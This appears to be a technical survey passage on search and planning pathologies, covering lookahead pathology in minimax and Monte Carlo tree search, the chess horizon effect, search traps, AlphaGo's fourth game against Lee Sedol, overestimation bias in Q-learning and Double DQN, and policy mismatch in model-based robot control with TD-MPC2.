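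In 1983, Nau had tried a different remedy, treating the evaluator's scores as independent probabilities of winning and combining them by the rules of probability instead of taking maxima and minima. This method removed the pathology in Pearl's game and made many more correct choices, but in a tournament of 3,200 games against minimax it won only slightly more often.

### Planning without an opponent

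Deeper search can also give worse moves when there is no opponent. A program that looks for a route or solves a puzzle takes the best score at every level, so it favours positions whose errors make them look better than they are, and no opponent's minimising step offsets this. Vadim Bulitko and colleagues found pathology in such a search in 2003. In one of their small trees, which *Pathology in Single Agent Search* discusses, the chance of a wrong first move is 46.1% when the program looks one move ahead and 48.6% when it looks two. Bulitko later observed the effect in the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, using a neural network to evaluate positions. Nau and colleagues found it in 19.7% of eight-puzzle positions.

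Tavčar (2012), in *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search*, generated 10,000 synthetic trees for each combination of branching factor (2 to 10), number of possible scores (2 to 300) and similarity between neighbours. The causes that mattered were the same as in two-player games, and similarity had the largest effect. When neighbours were as similar as possible, the pathology mostly disappeared whatever the branching factor. In randomly generated mazes, looking five moves ahead instead of one also did less harm when neighbouring positions were more alike.

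Deeper search can give worse moves in route-finding on maps from commercial computer games. *Thinking Too Much* presents this as a practical problem, whereas pathology in minimax is mostly a theoretical one. Luštrek found the effect common on these maps but not very strong. He attributed it to two features of the algorithm, which learns better estimates as it travels and replans only after every d steps, where d is its search depth. Learning worked best at small depths, and a shallower search also replans more often. These causes differ from the accumulation of leaf errors in minimax, so a route-finder that replanned after every step might show the effect less strongly.

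Researchers disagree on which kind of evaluator is safest. In Luštrek's synthetic trees, the pathology was less likely if the estimated total cost (the cost so far plus the estimated remainder) was never too high and did not fall along a path. In the eight-puzzle, however, Sadikov and Bratko found that estimates that were never too low prevented it. Luštrek's two properties do not guarantee safety, because Bulitko's small tree is pathological even though its evaluator has both.

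### Monte Carlo tree search in critical games

MCTS averages scores instead of passing up a single one. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether this protects it from choosing worse moves when it searches deeper. They used UCT, an older selection rule with no policy prior, which chooses the action with the highest Q(a) + c√(ln N / n(a)). After the search, their version plays the move with the highest average score.

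*Critical win-loss games* are artificial games designed to be large, have known true values and vary in difficulty. A program generates the tree from the root downwards, assigning each position its true value as it goes. In a lost position, every move loses. In a won position, one move chosen at random keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability κ, the *critical rate*. At κ = 0 no player can make a mistake, and at κ = 1 each won position has exactly one winning move. The rate is the same for both players, so neither has an advantage. Because the program creates positions only when the search reaches them, the games can be extremely deep.

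Averaging can fail even with a perfect evaluator. Suppose that κ is 1, each position has two moves, and the planner has one winning and one losing move. One level below the winning move, 2 of 2 positions are won for the planner, compared with 1 of 2 below the losing move. At the next level the counts are 2 of 4 and 1 of 4, and after that 6 of 8 and 5 of 8. The winning move leads to exactly one more won position at every level, which at the tenth level is a difference of one in 1,024. If the search visits positions evenly, the averages for the two moves become almost identical, and small differences in which positions it has reached can decide the choice. Minimax with the same evaluator would choose correctly at any depth, because it scores each move by the opponent's best reply.

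The theorem in the paper makes this precise. At κ = 1, UCT with a budget of N visits shows lookahead pathology, even with a perfect evaluator, if

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N))

The bonus for rarely tried moves then outweighs any possible difference between average scores, so the search fills the tree level by level. The condition requires c to be at least 330 for 100 visits and about 233,000 for 10,000 visits, although scores range only from 0 to 1. Nguyen and Ramanujan report often seeing the effect at much lower values in their experiments and write that the bound can probably be tightened.

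For those experiments they based the evaluators on real games. They collected the scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives, without search, to winning and losing positions, and drew scores for their artificial positions from these two distributions. The main games were 50 moves deep. For each combination of κ, branching factor, evaluator and c, they generated 500 games and ran UCT with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 visits. A setting counts as pathological if UCT chooses correct moves less often at a larger budget than at 10 visits.

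The critical rate had the largest effect. The last two columns in the table below are a rough calculation from the games' growth rule. They show the factor by which the difference between a good and a bad move, relative to independent noise in the evaluator, changes with each further level if the search visits all positions evenly. For b moves per position, this factor is √b × (1 − κ(1 − 1/b)). If it is below 1, the noise gradually hides the difference.

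| Critical rate κ | Result with UCT | Factor per level, 2 moves | Factor per level, 10 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More search gave worse moves in every setting | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | Worse moves mainly with many moves per position and high c | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | Almost no pathology | 1.06 | 1.74 |

The calculation does not account for random variation between trees or UCT's tendency to revisit promising moves, but it fits the experimental pattern, including the greater harm from large branching factors at κ = 0.9. It can also be used to estimate roughly how quickly accuracy declines as the tree grows. In one example, κ = 1, each position has two moves, and the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to true scores of 0 and 1. A planner that averages evenly chooses correctly almost every time with 15 positions below each move, about 80% of the time with 2,047, and 62%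 with 32,767.

The pathology persisted at κ = 1 in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep, and evaluators based on the game Othello gave similar results. When the search used the true value of every position instead of a noisy score, the decline occurred only when c was high. Averaging over too many bad replies can therefore cause the decline by itself if the search explores very evenly, while evaluator noise makes it appear at ordinary levels of exploration. Minimax with alpha-beta pruning also got worse with depth when its evaluator was noisy, particularly for κ of 0.7 and above, so replacing averages with minimax does not always solve the problem.

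These results are consistent with the proof that UCT eventually finds the best move, because that proof concerns an unlimited number of visits and guarantees little about any particular budget. In critical games, more exploration can make a finite search worse, although earlier work recommended it as protection against slow convergence.

The results were different in the classical games. In Pearl's game with independent squares, where minimax is pathological, UCT showed few signs of the problem, and its accuracy stayed roughly constant or improved with more visits. These games were small, with 20 turns of two moves or 8 turns of five, because the program has to store every final square. Nguyen and Ramanujan conclude that UCT probably becomes pathological only in large games with a more intricate structure.

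### Do real games have this structure?

Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess by scoring positions with Stockfish at a depth of 20 plies and counting how many alternative moves changed which side was ahead. In samples of about 20,000 positions each, 40% to 50% of positions had a rate above 0.9. Later in the game, the rates clustered near 0 and near 1. Nguyen and Ramanujan take this as support for studying games with a fixed κ, since a chess game would then consist of stretches with high rates and stretches with low ones.

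There are two reasons to interpret these rates cautiously. First, the measurement counts any positive score as a win. In a nearly equal opening position, many reasonable moves turn a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage without losing the game, so some of the high rates may reflect small changes in evaluation. Second, the measurement considers each position separately. In the model with κ = 1, both players have just one good move in every won position throughout the game. In chess, a player who has just gained a queen through an opponent's mistake usually has many winning moves, so the next critical rate would be low. The averages would converge only if a high rate continued for ten or twenty moves in a row, and the samples do not show how often that happens.

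The direct evidence for pathology in MCTS therefore still comes from synthetic games, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave real domains to future work. Their experiments also omit a policy prior, which in programs such as AlphaZero steers most visits away from poor replies and so reduces the even averaging that causes the failure. But a prior could also concentrate visits on the wrong replies. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that MCTS users plot decision quality against the number of visits in their own application before deploying it. In a real game, this requires a reference for the correct move, such as a table of solved endgames, because a much deeper search by the same program could repeat its mistakes.

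## Losses that the search does not reach

A planner can choose badly even without collecting many misleading scores, if one decisive reply lies just outside the part of the tree it searched. Programs that search to a fixed depth have a systematic form of this failure, the *horizon effect*. The planner faces a loss it cannot prevent, plays forcing moves that delay the loss past the depth limit, and then scores the position as if the danger had passed. Programmers had noticed examples since the 1950s. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named the effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973).

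### A bishop that White cannot save

Berliner's standard example is in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), and *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives it in modern notation. White is to move, and a black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps it by pushing a pawn from c5 to c4, and White can get at most a pawn for the bishop. The program searches three plies and then follows only captures. In the table, a pawn counts as 1, a bishop or knight as 3 and a rook as 5.

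| Line within three plies | Program's score for White | What follows | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.Bb3 c4 2.Bxc4 | −2, counting the recapture 2...bxc4 | Nothing more | −2 |
| 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 | −1 | 2...c4 3.Bxc4 bxc4 | −3 |

The pawn move 1.e5 attacks a black knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level, so Black's best reply is to capture the pawn. The bishop then retreats on the third ply, and Black has no capture that wins it. The quiet move 2...c4 does win it, but the program does not examine that move. It therefore plays 1.e5 and loses a pawn without saving the bishop.

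The threat returns on the next turn, and the program can now play 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop and again puts ...c4 just beyond the search limit. The program scores this line at −3, the same as losing the white bishop at once, and will prefer it if it rates bishops slightly above three pawns. The real result is −5. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, until a position in which they were well ahead became hopeless.

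The evaluator is right about 1.Bb3 and wrong about 1.e5, and the search chooses 1.e5 because of the error. In the optimizer's curse, a planner selects among errors that arise by chance. Here the search can produce the error itself, because each forcing move and its reply use up two plies of the search depth. A delay looks worthwhile whenever it gives up less material than the loss it hides. Searching two plies deeper would help in this position, because hiding the loss would then mean giving up a pawn and the difference between a rook and a bishop, which is more than the loss itself. But Berliner points out that similar examples are easy to construct for any given depth.

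An opponent can provoke the effect deliberately. Friedel describes an endgame against a 1983 chess computer in which he could capture a trapped knight but would then lose to the computer's pawns. He moved his king away instead. The computer gave up two pawns to postpone the knight's capture, and the game ended in a draw.

Berliner also described a *positive* horizon effect, in which the program plays for a gain that it cannot keep. In his example, White's knight would stand well on e5, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. A five-ply search finds that White can first exchange a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks, so that the knight arrives on the fifth ply. Black's pawn move comes on the sixth ply, beyond the search, so White gains nothing from the exchanges.

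Occasionally the error leads the search to the right move. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* describes a computer that found the knight sacrifice that solves a composed chess problem, apparently because its search had reached a distant checkmate. A reader showed that the sacrifice had only pushed an enemy pawn's promotion past the depth limit. After searching all night, the computer switched to a losing move.

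### Quiescence search and extensions

A program that searches no further than a fixed depth will capture a defended rook with its queen on the last ply, because the recapture lies beyond the limit. *Quiescence search* prevents this. At the depth limit, the side to move can accept the evaluator's score or try a capture, and the opponent then has the same choice. The sequence ends when no capture improves the result for the side to move.

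Quiescence search runs at every leaf. A three-ply search of a typical chess position without pruning has about 43,000 leaves, so each extra position examined per leaf adds another 43,000 evaluations. Programs limited this work by considering few moves besides captures, which is why Berliner's program missed 2...c4. Including quiet moves that attack trapped pieces would solve this position, but any kind of threat left out can still cause the same error.

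*Selective extensions* search some lines deeper than others. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 chess program searched each new best line two plies further to check that its advantage held. In Berliner's position, this would reveal that the threat to the bishop remains. The extension adds little work because it applies only to new best lines, but it exposes only threats that take one move to carry out.

Other programs extend the search when a player is in check, a remedy that the Chessprogramming wiki also mentions. If each check adds one ply to the depth limit, four checks and their replies use eight plies but raise the limit by four. Harmless checks can therefore still hide a loss from the search, but it takes twice as many as it would without the extension.

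Berliner wanted to remove the fixed limit and apply the same rules throughout the search. This is feasible only if the program considers very few moves per position. His program CAPS-II considered 1.5 to 3 on average and regularly reached ten plies, when the best programs reached about five. At three moves per position, ten plies produce about 59,000 lines, fewer than the 100,000 that five plies produce at ten moves per position. Because it considered so few moves, CAPS-II missed some tactics that a shallow search of every move would have found. It played weak chess overall.

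In a 1973 paper, Berliner argued that programs of the type then in use could not be extended to master level. The rating of Thompson's program Belle rose steadily with search depth up to eight plies, which suggests that he underestimated what depth alone could do. The horizon effect persisted, and the wiki quotes a 1992 survey by Tony Marsland that still calls it an unresolved defect. In *Frederic's chess tales*, however, Friedel says it is almost impossible to trick today's engines this way. In one of his old test positions, programs used to give away four pawns, and a won game, to save a rook. A modern engine finds a forced checkmate there within a second or two.

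Discarding unpromising moves also lets a program search deeper, but it creates a different blind spot. According to Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1992), the program Blitz originally discarded some moves in every position, and the time saved was often not worth the risk. A faster computer allowed its successor, Cray Blitz, to stop doing so. A program that examines every move cannot overlook an odd-looking reply within its depth limit, a guarantee that MCTS gives up.

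### Traps under a good average

MCTS has no depth limit, but it distributes a limited number of visits unevenly. It may follow one line for 20 plies while barely examining a refutation three plies from the root. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studies this problem using *search traps*. A move leads into a level-k trap if the opponent can then force a win within k plies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies always detects the trap.

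Such traps are common in chess. The researchers examined the positions reached after 47 plies in 200 grandmaster games and found that about 12% contained a trap of level 5 or lower. In games that mixed random moves with sensible ones, the figure at the same stage was about 15%. They expect such traps to be very rare in Go, where territory decides the game and a quick forced end is unlikely. They suggest that this difference is a major reason why MCTS succeeded in Go while minimax still dominated chess.

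They then ran UCT, an older form of MCTS that has no policy prior, on chess positions with known traps. Scores range from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the trap move should score −1. Each row of the table comes from one position.

| Level of trap | UCT's score for its best move | UCT's score for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
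| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move lower each time, but from level 3 upwards the differences were tiny because UCT averages the results of the lines it samples. Suppose the opponent has 35 moves at every turn and only one of them keeps the forced win. If the search samples moves evenly, the opponent plays every necessary move in one line out of 35 for a level-1 trap, one in 1,225 for level 3 and one in 42,875 for level 5. UCT soon starts to sample moves with better averages more often, but the opponent's first correct move averages little better than the others until the search has also found the later ones.

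Too few visits to the trap might also explain the scores, so the researchers started UCT in the trap itself and gave it up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. The score for a level-3 trap quickly fell to −1, but the score for a level-5 trap stayed above −0.15. With level-7 traps, UCT found the win in some runs after about five times the effort of minimax and missed it in others. Nearly 70% of its visits in the level-5 trap went deeper than five plies, past the point where the game was decided.

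A better evaluator helped minimax more than it helped UCT in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012). When neither search had any chess knowledge, UCT scored 74% against two-ply minimax and 96% against six-ply minimax. When both used the evaluator from the program GNU Chess, UCT with 50,000 visits was only about as strong as two-ply minimax.

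The same paper defines *soft traps*, in which the opponent can force a large advantage instead of a win. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, an eight-ply and a two-ply search disagreed strongly at least once about the value of the best move, which the paper counts as a soft trap. These experiments predate neural networks that suggest moves, so they do not show how often a program such as AlphaZero falls into traps.

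### How long MCTS can take to find the right line

UCT eventually finds the best move, but Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a tree in which this takes extraordinarily long. The tree has depth D and no opponent. At each step, the planner can leave the main path for a fixed reward or continue. The reward for leaving is (D − 1)/D at the first step, (D − 2)/D at the second and so on down to 0 at the last, where continuing gives a reward of 1. With D = 10, the rewards for leaving are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on, so the path to the best reward looks worse with every step. The search tries leaving first at each new position.

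Let n(d) be the number of visits to the position d steps along the main path when the search first finds the reward of 1. Until then, the average score for continuing is at least 1/D lower than the reward for leaving. The search continues only if the bonus for rarely tried moves makes up the difference, which requires

1/D ≤ √(2 ln n(d − 1) / n(d))

or, rearranged,

n(d − 1) ≥ exp(n(d) / 2D²)

The number of visits a position needs therefore grows exponentially with the number needed at the next position on the path. Coquelin and Munos describe the result as D − 1 nested exponentials. This overstates the growth for short paths, because the exponential has little effect until n(d) is several times 2D². Below that, the number of visits needed only doubles with each step back towards the root, since the search must take the better-looking exit at least as often as it continues.

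For D = 20, doubling gives at least 8,192 visits at the seventh step. The formula then requires about 28,000 visits at the sixth step and more than 10¹⁵ at the fifth, which is still five steps from the root.

This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and real games do not necessarily resemble it. But the same mechanism is relevant to chess, where a sacrifice can look worse for several moves before it wins. In a two-player search, the hidden line may be the opponent's refutation. Coquelin and Munos proposed a larger bonus that grows with the remaining depth. This removes the extreme delay, but it makes the search divide its visits almost evenly between the moves for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even in trees where the better branch is obvious.

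### Refutations with a low prior

With the selection formula that AlphaZero and MuZero use, the search can leave a move with a prior near zero untried for tens or hundreds of thousands of visits. If that move is the reply that refutes the planner's move, the planner's move keeps a good score until the search tries the reply. Even then, the first visit helps only if the value network scores the new position correctly or the search continues far enough below it.

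A program could visit every move and every reply at least once, but in chess, with 35 moves per position, this would take 35 + 35², or 1,260 visits, more than AlphaZero's 800. In Go, with around 250 moves per position, it would take about 63,000. The prior makes deep search possible with 800 visits by leading the search to skip most replies, which is safe only as long as the skipped replies are bad.

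### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, combined MCTS with a policy network and a value network. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Lee won the fourth game, playing white, after 180 moves (Google, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016).

The turning point was Lee's move 78, a wedge in the centre of the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, when the value network's output was around 70%, and that the output "dived on move 87", according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). The network's estimate was therefore badly wrong at move 79 and dropped sharply eight plies later. A search from move 79 could have corrected the error if it had given enough weight to positions like the one at move 87.

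After the match, Google wrote that move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. A prior this low could explain why the search had not explored the move in depth. It does not explain the mistake at move 79, because the search for that move began with move 78 already on the board. That mistake must have come from the value network, from low priors on later moves or from both, and DeepMind's public statements do not settle which.

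The wedge may not have been sound. In a forum thread from the day of the game, apetresc's *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), one player reports that two commentators could not make it work against correct replies. If the wedge was unsound, AlphaGo still had a good answer at move 79 that its search failed to find.

According to beSUCCESS, AlphaGo's lead researcher David Silver said after the game that a program that learns from self-play has "holes in its knowledge" that are hard to find through internal evaluations alone. He had predicted before the match that AlphaGo might lose one game this way, and in a later interview, summarised by Hsu (2020), he estimated that such holes affected about one game in five. DeepMind developed AlphaZero partly to eliminate these holes, yet KataGo, which also learns by self-play, still lost most of its games to the opponent trained to beat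 it.

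## Overestimation in learned value functions

A value network can be inaccurate on a position because its training data contained few similar positions. Some training methods also bias its estimates upwards by training the network on the highest of its own estimates, which repeats the optimizer's curse at every training step.

### How the bias enters training

The standard example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The program learns a function Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each real step, which yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

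r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The reward is real, but the rest of the target is an estimate by the same network. Training an estimate on other estimates is called *bootstrapping*. By the optimizer's curse, the target is too high on average, and the network learns the inflated value. That value then enters the targets of the states that lead to s.

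Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the effect can be. Suppose that all n actions in s′ have the same true value and that each estimate has an independent error, spread evenly between −ε and ε. Rescale each error to y = (error + ε) / 2ε, which lies between 0 and 1. All n rescaled errors are below y with probability yⁿ, so the largest of them averages n/(n + 1). Converting back gives 2εn/(n + 1) − ε, or

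c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The target multiplies this by γ, so one backup adds γε(n − 1)/(n + 1). For n = 10, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.81.

If the values in s′ are already too high by B, the new estimate is too high by γ(B + c). Repeated backups therefore raise the bias to 7.7 after ten rounds and 51 after a hundred, and it levels off at

γc / (1 − γ) = 0.81 / 0.01 = 81

With rewards of at most 1 per step, no state can be worth more than 100 at this discount. An error of at most 1% of that range has grown into a bias equal to 81% of the range. With γ = 0.9, the limit of the bias is only 7.4, because the discount shrinks old bias faster.

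The maximum bias grows with the number of backups between a state and the reward, so it can change decisions, whereas a bias that was the same everywhere would not. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 on entering a goal, with five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.98. The final step is worth 1, and the step before it should be worth 0.98. The maximum bias raises the estimate for that earlier step to 0.98 × (1 + 0.067) = 1.045, and estimates further from the goal rise towards 3.3. A robot acting on these estimates would stay away from the goal. Thrun and Schwartz show that this reversal occurs whenever γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 0.9375 here.

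They tested the prediction on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With their most successful method of approximating Q, learning worked at moderate discounts but failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of the neural networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

### What keeps the bias smaller in practice

The figure of 81 requires equally good actions in every state, fresh independent errors at every backup and an episode that never ends. Real tasks relax all three conditions. If the best action's advantage is too large for the errors to change which action ranks first, the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be small in games, where few moves are good, and close to its upper limit in fine-grained navigation, where many movements are about equally useful. Errors for different actions in the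 same state are often positively correlated, which also reduces the bias. When an episode ends, the target for its last step contains no value estimate.

Including more real rewards in each target also reduces overestimation. If each target contains three real rewards before the estimate, the discount on the estimate is γ³, and the limit in the example falls from 81 to about 27. Thrun and Schwartz recommended targets of this kind. Acting on the estimates also helps correct them, because an agent that takes an overrated action observes its actual result.

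The bias can arise even when the errors are not independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if a state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero and have a mean square of C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). This holds for errors from any source. With ten actions and C = 1, the minimum is 1/3, which occurs when nine actions are overrated by 1/3 and the tenth is underrated by 3.

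They also showed that overestimation can occur without any randomness. They gave ten actions identical true values and fitted a polynomial curve to exact samples of each action's value, with different sample points for each action. The maximum of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through every sample but made larger errors between samples, and the overestimation increased. A larger network trained on perfect data can therefore still overestimate.

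### Selecting with one estimate and scoring with another

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) applies the two-estimate remedy for the optimizer's curse to training. The program keeps two functions, Q₁ and Q₂, and assigns each experience at random to one of them. To update Q₁, it uses Q₁ to choose the best-looking action in s′ but takes that action's value from Q₂:

r + γ Q₂(s′, the action with the highest Q₁)

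The target can then be too low instead of too high. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and errors in Q₁ lead to the wrong choice 20% of the time. An accurate Q₂ then returns 0.8 on average instead of 1. Van Hasselt proved that the algorithm still converges to the optimal policy.

The 2015 study adapted this idea to DQN, DeepMind's program that learned Atari games from screen images. DQN already computed its targets with an older copy of its network, which it refreshed at regular intervals. In Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the older copy scores it. The two networks are not independent, and they are identical immediately after each refresh, so the correction is only partial.

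To measure overestimation, van Hasselt and colleagues compared the network's average value estimates with the discounted rewards that the trained program collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its estimates rose enormously as its scores fell. Double DQN's estimates were much more accurate, and its scores were generally higher. The table gives scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

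| Test on 49 games | DQN, median | Double DQN, median | DQN, mean | Double DQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting positions, 5 minutes | 93.5% | 114.7% | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| Positions from human play, 30 minutes | 47.5% | 88.4% | 122.0% | 273.1% |

The programs differed only in the training target, so the comparison isolates its effect. The effect varied between games. The score rose from 233% to 617% in Road Runner but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly inflated values.

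These results are more than ten years old, but *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning. The study, which returns to the original two-function design, says that bootstrapping can make overestimation persist throughout training.

### A planner that acts and a policy that does not

DQN acts on its own value estimates, so it visits the states it overestimates and can correct some of its errors. Adding a planner can remove part of this correction. The clearest evidence comes from TD-MPC2, a program for controlling simulated robots. It learns a dynamics model, a reward predictor, a value function Q and a *policy network*, which proposes an action directly from the state.

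At every step, the planner considers 512 sequences of three actions. It scores each by adding the predicted rewards to the value of the final state, concentrates new samples around the best sequences, and repeats this for six rounds. The robot performs only the first action of the resulting sequence and then plans again, a procedure called *model predictive control*. The planner is much better than the policy network alone. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports average scores of 657 with the planner and 367 without it on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks. On HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid robot tasks, the scores are 761 and 224.

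The value function, however, learns from the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the policy network's action, although the planner chose the action that led to s′ and will choose the next one too. Running the planner for every training target would be expensive, since one decision already takes 512 × 3 × 6 = 9,216 evaluations of the learned model. The program therefore learns the value of a weaker policy that hardly ever controls the robot.

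This is harmful because Q is inaccurate for the policy's actions. The program trains the policy network to choose actions with a high Q, which is another way of taking a maximum, so the network drifts towards actions whose Q is too high. The planner seldom performs those actions, so the stored data contain few real results for them. Q has to extrapolate from other actions, and bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states.

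*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *policy mismatch* and illustrates it with six connected states, two of which end the episode. The value estimates for these final states are wrong, and the worse one is overrated. From one starting state, a planner that looks one step ahead always reaches the better ending, worth 10, so it never visits the worse ending and never corrects that estimate. From another starting state, the same estimate leads the planner to the worse ending. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have gone to the worse ending immediately and corrected its estimate.

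### How large the gap is

Lin and colleagues measured the error at the start of each episode. They compared the learned value of the policy network with its average discounted return over 100 episodes and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Task | Dimensions of the action | Error in the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand (a one-legged robot) | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
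| Humanoid with hands, slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, run | 61 | 2,159% |

The largest percentages can be misleading, because a policy that falls over immediately earns almost nothing, and dividing by a small true value inflates the percentage error. Lin and colleagues also chose the start of the episode because errors accumulate there, which makes overestimation easier to see. But the errors in the harder tasks did not shrink towards zero as training continued. They arose even though programs of this family already compute their targets from the smaller of two value estimates, a standard guard against overestimation (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026, *Beyond Policy Alignment*).

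Planning ahead makes the robot depend less on these values. According to the paper's bounds, a three-step planner with γ = 0.99 is about a third as sensitive to value errors as a policy that takes the highest-valued action. This may be why TD-MPC2 performs well on some tasks despite overestimated values.

Lin and colleagues also argue that the mismatch reinforces itself. Value errors widen the performance gap between planner and policy, a wider gap makes their actions differ more, and the data then cover the policy's actions even less. With three planning steps and γ = 0.99, their theorem's upper bound on the gap after one round of training is at least 66 times the previous gap. This allows rapid growth but does not prove that it occurs, and they acknowledge that the bound is loose.

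An experiment on the humanoid running task gives more direct evidence. With a one-step planner, the value error grew almost linearly over two million training steps. With a three-step planner, it grew faster at first and then slowed. Overestimation remained large in both cases.

Spieler and Behnke later repeated the test on another task, Dog Run, and found a smaller gap that changed from overestimation early in training to underestimation at the end. They conclude that the mechanism may be more complex than a systematic upward bias.

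They also found a benefit to collecting data with the planner. They tested how well two versions of TD-MPC2's value function could predict the results of a strong policy from another program. The version trained without a planner predicted nearly the same low value for every episode, apparently because its training data contained no good behaviour. The version trained with the planner still underestimated the results, but by much less. Data from the planner can therefore help the value function learn about better actions, even if it covers the actions of TD-MPC2's own policy poorly.

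### Keeping the policy close to the planner

Lin and colleagues' remedy leaves the planner unchanged and constrains the policy network. Whenever the robot acts, the program stores μ, the probability distribution over actions at which the planner arrived. It then trains the policy π to maximise the average of

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

over the policy's own actions a. The α term rewards some randomness. The β term penalises actions that the planner was unlikely to take in that state, so the policy stays where real results exist. The constraint begins only once the learned values have reached a certain size. On one humanoid task that left about 100,000 steps of free exploration.

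The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced overestimation on all four tasks in the table, and by the end of training the average score on 13 humanoid tasks was more than twice TD-MPC2's. The average excludes a fourteenth task, whose rewards have a different scale. On seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the average improvement was slight. Most of it came from three tasks with the dog, which has more action dimensions than the suite's humanoid.

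The researchers varied the strength of the constraint on two difficult tasks. A β twenty times smaller worked about as well as the standard setting, as did a version that ignored Q and trained the policy only to imitate the planner. On these tasks, most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding unfamiliar actions, and it hardly matters how the policy improves within the familiar ones.

BMPC, another 2025 program, also trains its policy to imitate the planner. Spieler and Behnke measured smaller value errors for it than for TD-MPC2 on Dog Run. However, the stored actions that the policy imitates come from many earlier versions of the planner, most of them worse than the current one. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) argues that copying this mixture gives noisy training targets, and that strict copying can make the policy settle too early on a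 mediocre behaviour. Its method uses the planner's actions as a starting point and lets the policy depart from them if Q is high enough.

*GEM-MPC* (2026) addresses the outdated actions with a filter that uses a stored planner output for imitation only if the learned value function rates it at least as highly as the imitating policy's current action. This raises the limit on what the constrained policy can achieve, although the paper notes that a higher limit does not guarantee a better policy. Because the filter relies on learned values, an old action whose value is overestimated can still pass.

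Boyalakuntla and colleagues start from Lin and colleagues' program and also change what the value function learns from. Their targets cover three steps, using the real rewards that followed the planner's actions where the stored sequence contains them and the learned model for the rest. They also give more weight to imitating episodes that went well, which does not depend on Q, and lower the planner's score for final states whose value is uncertain.

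On the two humanoid tasks where Lin and colleagues' program was weakest relative to its targets, the average score rose from 98 to 387 (balancing on a difficult surface) and from 199 to 466 (hurdles). Results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 255 and 200. On the running task, where the constraint alone had worked well, the score fell from 852 to 658, with a standard deviation of 355.

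## How planners exploit errors in learned dynamics models

Robot planners such as TD-MPC2 rely on a learned dynamics model as well as on learned values, and errors in the model can mislead them in two ways. In *compounding error*, small mistakes build up over a long prediction, whichever actions the planner simulates, and can make a plan look better or worse than it is. In *model exploitation*, the planner prefers a plan because the model's errors make it look better than it is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

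### How prediction errors compound

A model that predicts one step at a time has to use each prediction as the input for the next. Suppose every prediction adds an error of at most ε, and every step multiplies the existing error by L. After k steps the error is at most

ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1) / (L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the limit is 0.10 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 (where the sum is kε), and 11.6 for L = 1.1. Long predictions can therefore be accurate when differences die out, as with a swinging door that comes to rest, but not when they grow, as with a falling pole.

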